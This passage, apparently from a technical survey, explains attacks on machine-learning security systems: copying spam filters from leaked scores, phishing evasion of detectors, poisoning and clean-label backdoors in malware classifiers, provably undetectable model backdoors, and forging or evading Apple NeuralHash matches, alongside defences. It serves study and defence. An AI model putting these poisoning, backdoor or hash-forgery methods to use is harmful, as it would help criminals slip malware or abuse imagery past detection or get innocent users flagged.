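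The emails are "suitable" if their equations are independent. If two words always appear together, for example, the equations are not independent, and the attacker learns only the sum of the two weights. Many classifiers convert the total into a probability p between 0 and 1, but the attacker can recover the total by computing log(p/(1 − p)). Rounding or a nonlinear model can prevent an exact solution. Attackers then need more queries and have to accept an approximate copy, as Pearce and Landers did.

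### How phishers get past detectors in use

Probably few criminals go to this trouble. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then got data from a cybersecurity company on a deep-learning detector of phishing websites that it had in service. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The researchers found that the vast majority of the phishing pages among them were simply unlike anything in the training data.

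*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* examines a few of the others more closely, and its project page has screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages. One part of the detector compared a page's appearance with that of known brands' websites. If a page looks like a bank's but has a different web address, it is probably a fraud. The phishers had altered the branding enough to make the comparison fail, but presumably not enough to alert a customer.

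PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of MITRE's record of the case, lists how often each trick was used. Attackers most often changed the style of the company's name (25 times), blurred the logo (23) or cropped it (20). They also left out the name (16) or the logo (13), stretched the logo (11) or put a pattern in the background (8). The full list adds up to 147, so if it covers the same 100 pages, some pages used more than one trick. These tricks require no knowledge of machine learning. They defeated only the visual model, and other parts of the system still identified the pages as phishing.

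The company selected pages that the detector was unsure about, which limits what can be concluded from them. An attacker with a good substitute model would aim for a confident verdict of "harmless", and the experts would never have seen a page that got one. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

Later work supports the view that phishers use simple methods, but suggests that many of these methods don't target the model. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied messages that had passed every layer of security and that employees of five companies reported over ten months. To examine them, the researchers had to build a tool to overcome cloaking, in which a website shows the phishing page to likely victims and something harmless to a scanner. *PhishLumos* (2025)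 describes a similar problem with phishing web addresses that Japan's national computer emergency team published between January 2023 and March 2025. Human analysts had verified every address, yet automated services often failed to retrieve the phishing content. Cofense's *Phishing Kits Uncovered* lists other ways of hiding a phishing page, such as linking to it through a legitimate file-sharing site or putting the link in a QR code.

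A classifier cannot recognise a fake login page if the scanner retrieves an error message instead. The problem has to be fixed in the ordinary software that fetches pages, because a more robust model would still receive only the error message.

### What an attack costs

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, criminals choose the method that works with the least effort. Researchers usually measure that effort in queries, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used only 320 but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an algorithm.

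A review of four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning, of which only three gave a cost in dollars. None counted human effort. A practitioner quoted in the same work says that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no shared trait that would reveal them, rather than computing an adversarial example.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes much the same argument about network intrusion detectors. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and adds no new evidence about criminals. It also correctly notes that real attackers cannot see a deployed model's gradients. However, the researchers who attacked Kaspersky's detector couldn't see them either, and the gradients of their substitute model were good enough for the attack.

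Attackers can also search by trial and error, without gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. *Raze to the ground* (2023) describes a search of this general kind against detectors of phishing pages. The search altered the pages' code without changing how they looked or worked, and 30 queries were enough to ruin the performance of the leading detectors from research. Criminals don't seem to use gradients, but they could turn to this kind of search if they start to find logo editing too slow or unreliable. Phishers often use ready-made kits, and if someone built an automated search into one, the engineering work that now puts phishers off would only have to be done once for the kit's many users.

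### Hiding scores, limiting queries and spotting probes

Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to non-existent addresses, so that no bounce message carries scores back to the sender. Customers could also remove the header. Some use it to see how the filter reached its results, but Proofpoint said that removing it would not make the filter less effective. Either change would have closed the leak that Pearce and Landers used. But an attacker who has a mailbox behind the same filter can still see which test messages arrive and train a substitute on those verdicts, although this is slower than copying the filter from its scores.

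Keeping the model's design secret helps even less. Proofpoint's *AI Model Card* (2026) withholds the training method to protect the company's detection techniques. This may make it harder for an attacker to choose a good substitute model, but extraction requires only inputs and the model's answers to them.

A limit on queries works best against an attacker who wants an accurate copy. Recovering the weights of a linear filter with 10,000 words takes 10,001 scored emails, so a limit of a few hundred would prevent this. It would not stop a search that needs 30 queries, or an attacker who trains a substitute on their own data and sends only the finished message. Limits are also hard to enforce on email, because an attacker can spread the queries over many sending addresses.

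Defenders can also look for signs of probing, such as a long series of nearly identical messages. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, including repeated queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, an attacker can't easily tell which change affected it, or even whether a learned model was involved. These defenses should work well against automated searches. They will do less against an expert who needs only a few attempts, and nothing against a phisher who cloaks a page and never probes the detector.

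A copy also goes out of date when the original changes. Proofpoint said it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that its newer engine could not be copied in bulk because its scoring changed in real time and differed for each recipient. That seems right for an exact copy, but the company gave no test results. A general tendency to score businesslike words favorably may well outlast many updates. Similarly, most of the disguises that Yang and colleagues made for antivirus products still worked months later. By 2026, Proofpoint was also retraining its models on missed attacks and false alarms confirmed by its analysts. Retraining can correct an error only after someone has noticed it, and it gives attackers a reason to tamper with the examples, as spammers tried to do with Gmail's filter.

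## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in malware detectors

Malware detectors need a constant supply of new training examples. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day, far more than analysts could examine by hand. Many security companies therefore get files from threat feeds such as VirusTotal, which accept uploads from anyone, and label them with the verdicts of the antivirus products there. According to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files and have particular trouble covering the variety of harmless software. An attacker can upload files and wait for someone to train on them, but cannot directly control the labels.

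### Spam filters that learn the wrong words

Spam filters showed the same weakness in 2004, when Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that the filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

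In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker can only send emails and that the victim correctly labels all of them as spam. SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

P(w) = N_H · S(w) / (N_H · S(w) + N_S · H(w))

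Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and S(w) and H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose a client's name appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 2 of 5,000 spam emails. Its score is 0.09. If the attacker sends 101 spam emails containing the name, the score rises to 0.83. A commoner word, found in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails, also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.23. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, which this example leaves out.)

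Adding a word to an attack email does not weaken the effect of the others, so the attacker can include an entire dictionary. The researchers used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates how much text the attack added, because the emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

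An attacker can also try to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains the competitor's name and products. In a test with 20 target emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the emails. The attacker sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000.

Nelson and colleagues proposed a check on training data called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a small filter with and without each new message, compares the two versions on other mail, and excludes any message that makes the filter clearly worse. In a small trial, the check caught every dictionary-attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect attack emails aimed at a single message, because they do little harm until that message arrives.

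### A trigger hidden in harmless programs

Severi and colleagues designed a *clean-label* poisoning attack, in which every poisoned example has its correct label. The attacker chooses a trigger, which is a set of features with a particular value for each, such as an unusual timestamp and an unusual version number. The attacker gives these values to a few thousand harmless programs and uploads them. Antivirus products correctly label the programs harmless. A detector trained on them learns that programs with this combination are harmless, so the attacker can get malware past it by giving the malware the same values.

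The attacker chooses the features using SHAP, which explains a model's decision by dividing its score for a file into a contribution from each feature. A contribution is positive if the feature points towards malware and negative if it points towards harmless software. The attacker picks the features with the largest contributions in either direction, since these most influence the verdict. For each feature, the attacker picks either a very rare value or one that contributes little in either direction. Few ordinary files with these values contradict the poisoned ones, so a small number of poisoned files can move the model's decision boundary.

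The researchers tested the attack on three kinds of file. The last column covers only malware that the detector had caught before the attack.

| Data set | Detector | Features in trigger | Poisoned share of training data | Triggered malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER (Windows programs) | Decision trees | 8 | 1% | under 3% |
| EMBER (Windows programs) | Neural network | 32 | 1% | 5% |
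| Contagio (PDF files) | Random forest | 30 | 1.5% | 21% |
| DREBIN (Android apps) | Weighted sum | 30 | 2% | 43% |

The poisoned detectors performed almost exactly as before on ordinary files, so a company checking a new version against its usual test set would not notice the backdoor. The attacker does not need access to the company's model, because a trigger developed on one of the two Windows detectors also worked on the other.

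For Windows programs, these results assume that the attacker can set any of 2,351 features. Most are produced by a hash function, which makes them very hard to set on purpose, and others depend on each other. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that could set 17 of the features in real programs and tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious files. All the harmless programs it managed to alter kept their benign label. The altered malware still worked in 61% to 66% of cases, which is enough for an attacker who can discard the failures.

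### Looking for the poisoned files

A trigger made of rare values is effective but conspicuous, because once it combines three or four features, no ordinary file in the training data matches it. Severi and colleagues therefore also built triggers from common values. They took the feature that pointed most strongly towards harmless software, chose a common value of it, discarded all files without that value, and repeated the process on the rest. Hundreds or thousands of real harmless programs already have the resulting combination.

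They then tested whether a defender could find the poisoned files with an isolation forest, an algorithm that flags examples that are easy to separate from the rest. These results are for the decision-tree detector, with triggers limited to the 17 features and 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training data).

| Values in the trigger | Triggered malware caught after the attack | Poisoned files removed | Triggered malware caught after removal and retraining |
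|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 59% | 6,000 | 99% |
| Least influential | 56% | 6,000 | 99% |
| Common among harmless files | 83% | 204 | 84% |

The isolation forest removed all the conspicuous poisoned files, but it also removed about 11,000 clean ones. It worked only when it was limited to the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. Two other methods each removed about 45,000 clean files or more. One of them found more than half of the conspicuous poisoned files, and the other found about a sixth. Every method found less than a third of the files with the inconspicuous trigger, but that trigger was also weak, since the detector still caught 83% of the malware carrying it.

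Later work suggests that attackers can avoid much of this trade-off. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, 2026) repeated the attack on the 2018 EMBER data and on 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024, again with 1% poisoning. When they put the trigger in randomly chosen harmless files, the rarest trigger values let 78% of malware through on the older data but only 16% on the newer. When they chose harmless files that resembled malware, the rates rose to 98% and 99%. Such files lie close to the boundary between the two classes, where poison has more effect. *RAMP* (2026) cites two earlier studies that also found that the choice of files matters.

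An isolation forest still caught every file with the rarest values, but Utomo and colleagues also tried values that have little influence and often occur together. On the newer data, this trigger let 99% of malware through, and the isolation forest found only 10% of the poisoned files. Real attacks would probably do worse, because the attacker in these tests knew all of the victim's training data, and the researchers edited only lists of features and built no working programs.

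### Getting the wrong label

Dolejš and colleagues altered real malware and added it to the training data of a detector that regularly takes in new files. The altered malware did not harm the detector when they labelled it correctly. When they labelled it harmless and it made up 2.85% of the data, the detection rate fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. Severi and colleagues thought attackers could not control the labels that antivirus products assign, which, if true, would rule out some kinds of poisoning.

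Much of this drop probably came from the threshold, which rose from 0.60 to 0.79 when the detector was retrained. False alarms also fell, and a measure of performance across all thresholds hardly changed. A defender who reset the threshold using trusted files might therefore recover most of the loss.

Two projects from 2026 show that attackers can change labels. An attacker can make a harmless file look malicious by copying into it a pattern that antivirus products look for. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues inserted malicious files, some under 100 bytes, into a resource folder of harmless Android apps, which never ran them. All 160 of the altered apps they uploaded to VirusTotal triggered alarms, from an average of 13 of 62 products. They also uploaded 20,284 apps that they had repackaged without adding anything malicious, and none triggered an alarm. Common learned detectors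 ignore the resource folder, so they can't distinguish the altered apps from harmless ones except by the malicious label.

Lan and colleagues then simulated an attack on TikTok's reputation. They added five slightly different copies of the app, labelled as malware, to about 32,000 training apps. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, four of the five detectors flagged the real TikTok in every trial, and the fifth did so in 80% of trials. At a stricter threshold that allowed 0.1%, two of the detectors never flagged it with only five copies in the training data. Reducing a detector's overall performance took far more poisoned data. Mislabelling 1% of the harmless training apps lowered the decision-tree detector's detection rate at the stricter threshold only from 85.2% to 83.9%.

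Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, caused malicious programs to be labelled harmless and harmless ones to be labelled malicious. They overwrote the few bytes that made antivirus products recognise a malicious program, or copied such bytes into a harmless one. They then made up to 100 slightly different copies of each altered file and trained eight detectors on data that included them, using labels from 13 antivirus products. On average, the detectors misjudged 92% of the 60 original programs. The copies of each program made up only 0.06% of the training data, but the copies of all 60 made up 3.7%.

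On the real VirusTotal, the attack worked fully only in making harmless programs look malicious. Thirty harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 25.9, well above the threshold of about ten that data-set builders commonly use to label a file malicious. Thirty malicious programs went from an average of 52.4 detections to 29.4, so they would still be labeled malicious. So far, there is stronger evidence that an attacker can use this method to get a rival's software blocked than to get malware through.

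Standard checks on training data did little against either attack. Lan and colleagues tested one that removes an example if its nearest neighbours have different labels. The poisoned copies are each other's nearest neighbours, so the check left most of them in place. It also damaged some unpoisoned detectors, cutting one detection rate from 67% to 19%. Yang and colleagues tried six defences, and the attack still succeeded against 82% to 87% of its targets.

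Yang and colleagues recommend limiting the number or weight of nearly identical files, since their attack depends on many copies. They also suggest recording where each file came from and running files in a sandbox when antivirus products disagree about them, but they did not test any of these measures. A limit on copies looks promising against an attack that needs 100 copies, but it would have to be very strict to stop one that needs five.

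Companies can also screen files with several models before training on them. Dolejš and colleagues accepted a file only if three models, each using a different kind of feature, agreed on it. This blocked 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware and kept 84.5% of clean files. But the most lightly altered malware had done the most damage in their earlier test, and they don't say exactly how much of it the filter blocked.

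### The VirusTotal incident

MITRE's catalogue includes a case in which someone may have tried to poison a threat feed. An early version of the record, *VirusTotal Poisoning*, describes an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples in a short time. The samples contained the same text, had the same compile time, and shared 74% to 98% of their code. Investigators found that someone had used metame, which rewrites a program's code, to produce variants of one original file. AVID (2023) credits the case to McAfee's threat research team and notes that some of the variants could not run but still received the ransomware family's label.

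The case shows that someone could send a batch of machine-made files to a shared feed and have antivirus products label them as a known threat, even when the files did not work. It does not show that any company trained a model on the files or that any detector got worse. PromptRiskDB classes the case as an incident by an unknown actor, who may only have been checking whether rewritten ransomware could get past scanners. Most of the labels were also arguably correct, and correctly labelled malware did no harm in the experiments by Dolejš and colleagues.

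### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company that buys a finished model has to trust its supplier, who controls the whole training process and does not need to slip poisoned data into a feed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can reverse the model's answer by slightly changing almost any input. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as does most modern cryptography. The meaning of "undetectable" depends on how much the tester can see.

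In the black-box setting, the tester can submit inputs to the model but cannot look inside it. The supplier uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The supplier adds a signature checker to an ordinary model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

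This method works for any model if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). A tester who could inspect the model's internals might well notice the checker, but still could not trigger the backdoor. Seeing some triggered inputs would not help anyone make new ones. Malware seems well suited to this method, since a malware author could store a signature in bytes that never run.

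In the white-box setting, the tester receives everything, including the model's weights, its training data and the random numbers used in training, and still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. The proof covers only two simple kinds of neural network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. One of them computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest supplier draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random from a bell curve and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest supplier draws each gᵢ so that adding a secret vector k to the input changes gᵢ·x by roughly a whole number plus one half. This reverses the sign of every cosine in the sum, and therefore the verdict. To distinguish these gᵢ from honestly drawn ones, a tester would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that are hard enough to base encryption on.

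The supplier can follow the agreed training method on the customer's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. But anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, then use k on any input. It is also unknown whether this backdoor would survive further training by the customer. The signature-based backdoor can survive it, because the supplier can rewrite any network so that ordinary training no longer changes it.

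Customers could ask for a mathematical proof that the supplier trained the model correctly, but they would also have to make sure that the random numbers used in training were really random. This may eventually be practical when the supplier only provides computing power. It is much harder when the customer is also paying for the supplier's expertise and does not know the correct training procedure.

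### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered smoothing, which averages the model's answers over randomly altered copies of the input. This protects against a backdoor that needs only a small change to the input, but a supplier who expects smoothing can design one that needs a larger change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that the supplier can also corrupt every answer near a chosen input.

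Their own method runs the model on inputs that look like random ordinary ones, and works out the answer for the original input from the outputs. They illustrate this with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at a limit n as a clock does, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P again to add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with many values of u, the most common result is almost certainly correct, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs P gets wrong.

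Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods can neutralise backdoors in a model, however well hidden, without looking at its code or weights. The model must be accurate on average, and the true answers must have a suitable structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or to a shallow decision tree. The methods then guarantee that the customer gets essentially the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor, and that these answers are accurate on average, though a particular answer can still be wrong.

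The inventors call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work in practice. Malware detection looks difficult, though. In the addition example, the user can combine two answers because addition follows a simple rule, but no similar rule is known for inferring whether a program is malicious from the verdicts on several unrelated programs.

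## Forged matches and missed matches in Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos users upload to iCloud, its online storage service, without learning anything about their other photos. The plan combined the NeuralHash network, which turns each photo into a short code (a *hash*), with a cryptographic protocol for comparing the codes. The attacks that followed targeted the network, not the cryptography. Researchers extracted the network from Apple's software and used it to make harmless photos match and known images fail to match.

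### From a photo to a hash

A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so a list of such hashes would miss any picture that someone had resized or saved again. A *perceptual hash* should stay the same, or nearly so, after such edits, but differ for a different picture.

Apple (2021) stated that NeuralHash "is not an ML classifier". It is true that Apple did not train it on illegal images or teach it to recognise what a photo shows. But it is still a learned component, with 1.8 million parameters adjusted in training so that altered copies of one picture give similar outputs and different pictures give dissimilar ones. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works. The network turns a photo of 360 × 360 pixels into a list z of 128 numbers. The software multiplies this list by a fixed matrix B, which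 gives 96 numbers, and keeps only their signs:

bit i of the hash = 1 if (B·z)ᵢ is above zero, otherwise 0

Each bit records which side of a boundary the photo lies on. If a photo is close to any of the 96 boundaries, a slight change is enough to give it a different hash.

### What the protocol proves

Private set intersection lets two parties find out which items their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains Apple's variant, which reveals the common items only if there are more than a set number of them. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

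In Apple's design, every iPhone carries an encrypted copy of the database that it cannot read. For each photo it uploads, the phone computes the hash and attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" containing a low-resolution copy of the photo. Each matching voucher gives Apple's server one piece of a key. The server can use the pieces only once an account's matches exceed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30, and it can then open the matching vouchers but no others. The phone also sends some fake vouchers so that Apple cannot count an account's matches below the threshold. Apple's staff would then look at the low-resolution copies from the opened vouchers and report confirmed cases to a child safety organisation.

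The cryptography guarantees that Apple learns nothing about photos that don't match, and that the phone never learns which photos do. These guarantees apply only to the comparison of 96-bit hashes, and the protocol relies entirely on the neural network to produce hashes that represent the photos faithfully. If a photo of a dog has the same hash as an illegal image, the protocol correctly reports a match, and if someone alters an illegal image until its hash changes, the protocol correctly reports no match.

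### Forcing a photo to match

Struppek and colleagues tested this with 10,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and used the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures in place of the secret database. For each photo, they chose the dog hash closest to the photo's own and then followed the network's gradient to adjust the pixels, minimising

(1/96) · Σ max(0, −yᵢ·hᵢ) − λ · SSIM(x, original)

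Here yᵢ is the i-th of the 96 numbers that the software reduces to bits, and hᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on the bit the attacker wants. The sum penalises every number with the wrong sign. SSIM measures how similar two images look, with 1 for identical images, and λ sets its weight.

The attack produced an exact match for 90.81% of the photos, after an average of 1,190 steps. The average SSIM was 0.96. Most of the altered photos contained patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. Matching the closest of 20,580 hashes is easier than matching one particular hash, so an attacker who knew only a few hashes in the database would probably have to change the photos more.

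### Hiding a known image

Evading a match is easier than forging one because any change to the hash is enough. Struppek and colleagues tried three versions of a gradient attack on the same 10,000 photos.

| Pixels the attack could change | Photos whose hash changed | Average SSIM | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.9999 | 5 |
| Edges of objects only | 99.95% | 0.9996 | 150 |
| As few as possible | 98.21% | 0.9989 | 3,095 |

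The last version changed an average of about 22 of the 129,600 pixels.

In these figures, an attack succeeds if it changes even one bit of the hash, which would not be enough if the system also accepted near matches. But the attack still succeeded for every photo when it had to change more than half of the bits, with an average SSIM of 0.96.

An attacker can also change a photo's hash without gradients, using an ordinary photo editor. Across 1.28 million images, mirroring a photo changed an average of 29% of its hash bits, and the recipient can mirror it back. Rotating a photo by one degree changed more than 5%. NeuralHash was more robust to changes in colour saturation and to moderate compression, which changed about 2% of the bits. That is still about two bits out of 96, so a system that accepted only exact matches would miss many images that nobody had tried to disguise.

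A hash also leaks some information about its photo. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to guess, from the hash alone, which of 1,000 kinds of object a photo showed. It was right 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. With 85 broader categories, it was right 8.76% of the time, compared with 1.2% for guessing. One hash is weak evidence, but a large set from the same person could roughly indicate what they photograph. Apple's protocol would have hidden the hashes of non-matching photos from the company, so this leak matters more for simpler systems that send hashes directly to a server.

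### Attacks without access to the network's weights

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, attacked five widely used perceptual hashes, including one from Facebook. None contains a neural network, so the results don't apply directly to NeuralHash. Their black-box attack makes small random changes to an image and estimates a gradient from how far those changes move its hash. It evaded detection for more than 99.9% of images while preserving their content. Replacing NeuralHash with a hand-written algorithm would therefore not have prevented evasion.

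The defender could accept hashes that are further apart as matches, but Jain and colleagues estimated that a tolerance large enough to make their attack hard would probably flag more than a billion images a day. Adding altered images to the database would not help much either, since the attack alters images differently each time.

Apple can't realistically keep the algorithm from attackers when it runs on their phones. After outsiders extracted the NeuralHash model from a released version of the iPhone's software, Apple called this "expected behavior". It had invited security researchers to inspect the code to confirm that it compared photos only with the official database, but the same access also lets attackers compute gradients.

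Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, found a simpler weakness. They blended pairs of unrelated images:

blend = α · (first image) + (1 − α) · (second image)

An ideal perceptual hash would give a half-and-half blend of two images a hash unrelated to either image's. With NeuralHash, the share of bits that the blend's hash had in common with each image's hash changed almost linearly with α. An attacker can therefore roughly predict a blend's hash without knowing anything about the network.

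Bhatia and Meng evaded detection by blending each image with just enough of a second one to change its hash. This worked for all 10,000 pairs, with an average SSIM of 0.981, though a few images were visibly altered. They also searched for blends of 250 images whose hash came close to a chosen target. They never found an exact match, but on average about 80% of the bits agreed, compared with 50% for unrelated images. They propose applying the cryptographic hash SHA-256 to NeuralHash's output. This stops an attacker from getting gradually closer to a target and stops the hash from leaking information about a photo's content, but they acknowledge that it does nothing to prevent evasion.

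### What it takes to get an innocent user reviewed

Suppose an attacker wants Apple's staff to review an innocent person's account, and the system requires t matches. If the attacker knows enough of the hashes in the database, they can trigger the review with t forged photos. About 9% of attempts to forge a photo fail, but the attacker can check each forgery on their own computer, so a failure only takes extra time. With t = 30, about 33 attempts should be enough.

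Finding out which hashes are in the database is harder. The security blog Educated Guesswork lists the database's secrecy as one of three protections against forged matches, along with a second hash and human review. An attacker might use a leaked list or compute hashes from illegal images they have. However, Apple planned to include only hashes supplied by at least two child safety organisations in different jurisdictions, and the phone never reveals whether a photo matched. If only a share s of the attacker's target hashes are in the database, the attacker needs about t/s photos. The photos must also end up in the victim's iCloud library, so sending them is not enough unless the victim or an app saves them there.

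Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's server would run a second, different perceptual hash on the low-resolution copies and compare the results with the database again. Apple chose this step to reject photos altered to fool NeuralHash. The attacker has no copy of the second hash and gets no feedback from it, so they can only hope that their forgeries also pass it. If a share r of the real matches also pass the second hash, and t of them must do so, the attacker needs about t/(s·r) photos. The values of s and r below are invented.

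| Targets in the database (s) | Forgeries that pass the second hash (r) | Photos needed for t = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | no second hash | 30 |
| 50% | no second hash | 60 |
| 50% | 10% | 600 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 60,000 |

Apple did not specify how many photos must pass the second hash. If one were enough, the attacker in the last row would need about 2,000 photos instead of 60,000. It would be hard to add either number of photos to someone's library unnoticed.

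Struppek and colleagues object that a server-side hash requires the provider to be able to read users' photos. This is a serious objection to a server that hashes every photo, but Apple's would have hashed only the low-resolution copies from matching vouchers. The server could already open those by then, so the added loss of privacy was small. The second hash does not help with evasion, because the server never applies it to an image that NeuralHash has missed.

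Apple's last safeguard was its reviewers, who would see that a picture of a dog was not illegal and would not report the account. This safeguard is convincing for most forgeries, but it is weaker if the attacker starts with legal pornography, because a reviewer would have to judge a person's age from a low-resolution copy. Even if the review cleared the user, Apple's staff would see any of the user's own private photos that happened to match.

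### Matches that nobody forged

Apple also tested for accidental matches by comparing 100 million ordinary photos with the database, and it found three. To be cautious, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and said that a threshold of 30 matches would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

If false matches are independent, the chance of getting 30 reaches one in a trillion only when almost six are expected. At Apple's assumed rate, that would take a library of nearly six million photos, so the threshold looks generous.

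Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, give a reason to doubt the assumed rate. They hashed 202,599 unaltered photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 pairs of clearly different photos with identical hashes. The first pair appeared after about 70,000 photos, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need about 2⁴⁸, or 280 trillion. They found 270 collisions when they heavily blurred the faces, and none in a collection of photos without people.

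At the rate for unblurred faces, about one pair in 1.7 billion shares a hash. If the database contained a million faces, 10,000 face photos would produce about six false matches, and the chance of reaching 30 would be about Apple's limit of one in a trillion. A keen photographer might well have that many photos. The assumption that false matches are independent is also doubtful, because people take many nearly identical photos and one false match may bring several others. However, the face rate may overstate the risk, since celebrity portraits look more alike than most people's photos and Apple's own test was far larger. An innocent user would still have been unlikely to reach 30 false matches, but the one-in-a-trillion figure depends on assumptions that may not hold for photos of faces.

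In the same experiment, at least 4,629 of the celebrity photos were copies or near-copies that should have shared a hash with another photo, but 64.7% of them did not. This rate of missed matches counts only identical hashes as matches. Accepting near matches would lower it but produce more false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Apple reproduced all their results.

By then, Apple had long since cancelled the plan. It first postponed the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, then announced the cancellation in December 2022. NeuralHash remains on Apple's devices for a purpose the company has not disclosed, and Apple updated it around the end of 2023 without explanation. The new version produced similar collisions, with more of them among blurred faces.

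### DualShield

Other companies still use perceptual hashes to find copies of images they have removed, so a defence would be useful even without Apple's plan. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) presented DualShield, which protects an existing hash against evasion without retraining it. Its first part, *hardening*, slightly alters an image before publication so that later changes are less likely to stop it matching. Its second part, *smoothing*, decides whether two images match by comparing thousands of randomly altered copies of them and taking the majority result.

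The researchers tested eight learned hashes, counting two images as a match if no more than 20% of their hash bits differed. On average, DualShield cut the success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6% to 11.8%, and that of black-box attacks from 20.6% to 1.3%. NeuralHash did worse than average, with a fall from 100% to 20.6% for white-box attacks and from 35.2% to 4.4% for black-box ones. The white-box results for NeuralHash depend heavily on how much the attacker may change the image:

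| Size of change allowed | No defence | Smoothing only | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 43.7% | 0% |
| 90 | 100% | 76.0% | 1.7% |
| 180 | 100% | 94.3% | 60.0% |

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which each range from 0 to 1. A change of size 180 badly damages the picture, with an average SSIM of about 0.2, but an abuser may accept this damage if the content is still recognisable.

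DualShield also comes with a *certified radius*, a size of change below which no attack can turn a match into a non-match. The radius is about 0.3 for all eight hashes. Spread evenly over the 786,432 colour values in a test image, that is less than a tenth of one brightness step on a 256-step scale. The attacks in the table were 130 to 600 times larger than the radius, so the guarantee does not cover them, and a better attack might reverse some of the drop in success rates. The radii are nearly identical because they are at the method's ceiling. With the researchers' settings, it cannot certify more than 0.2993 even if every comparison agrees.

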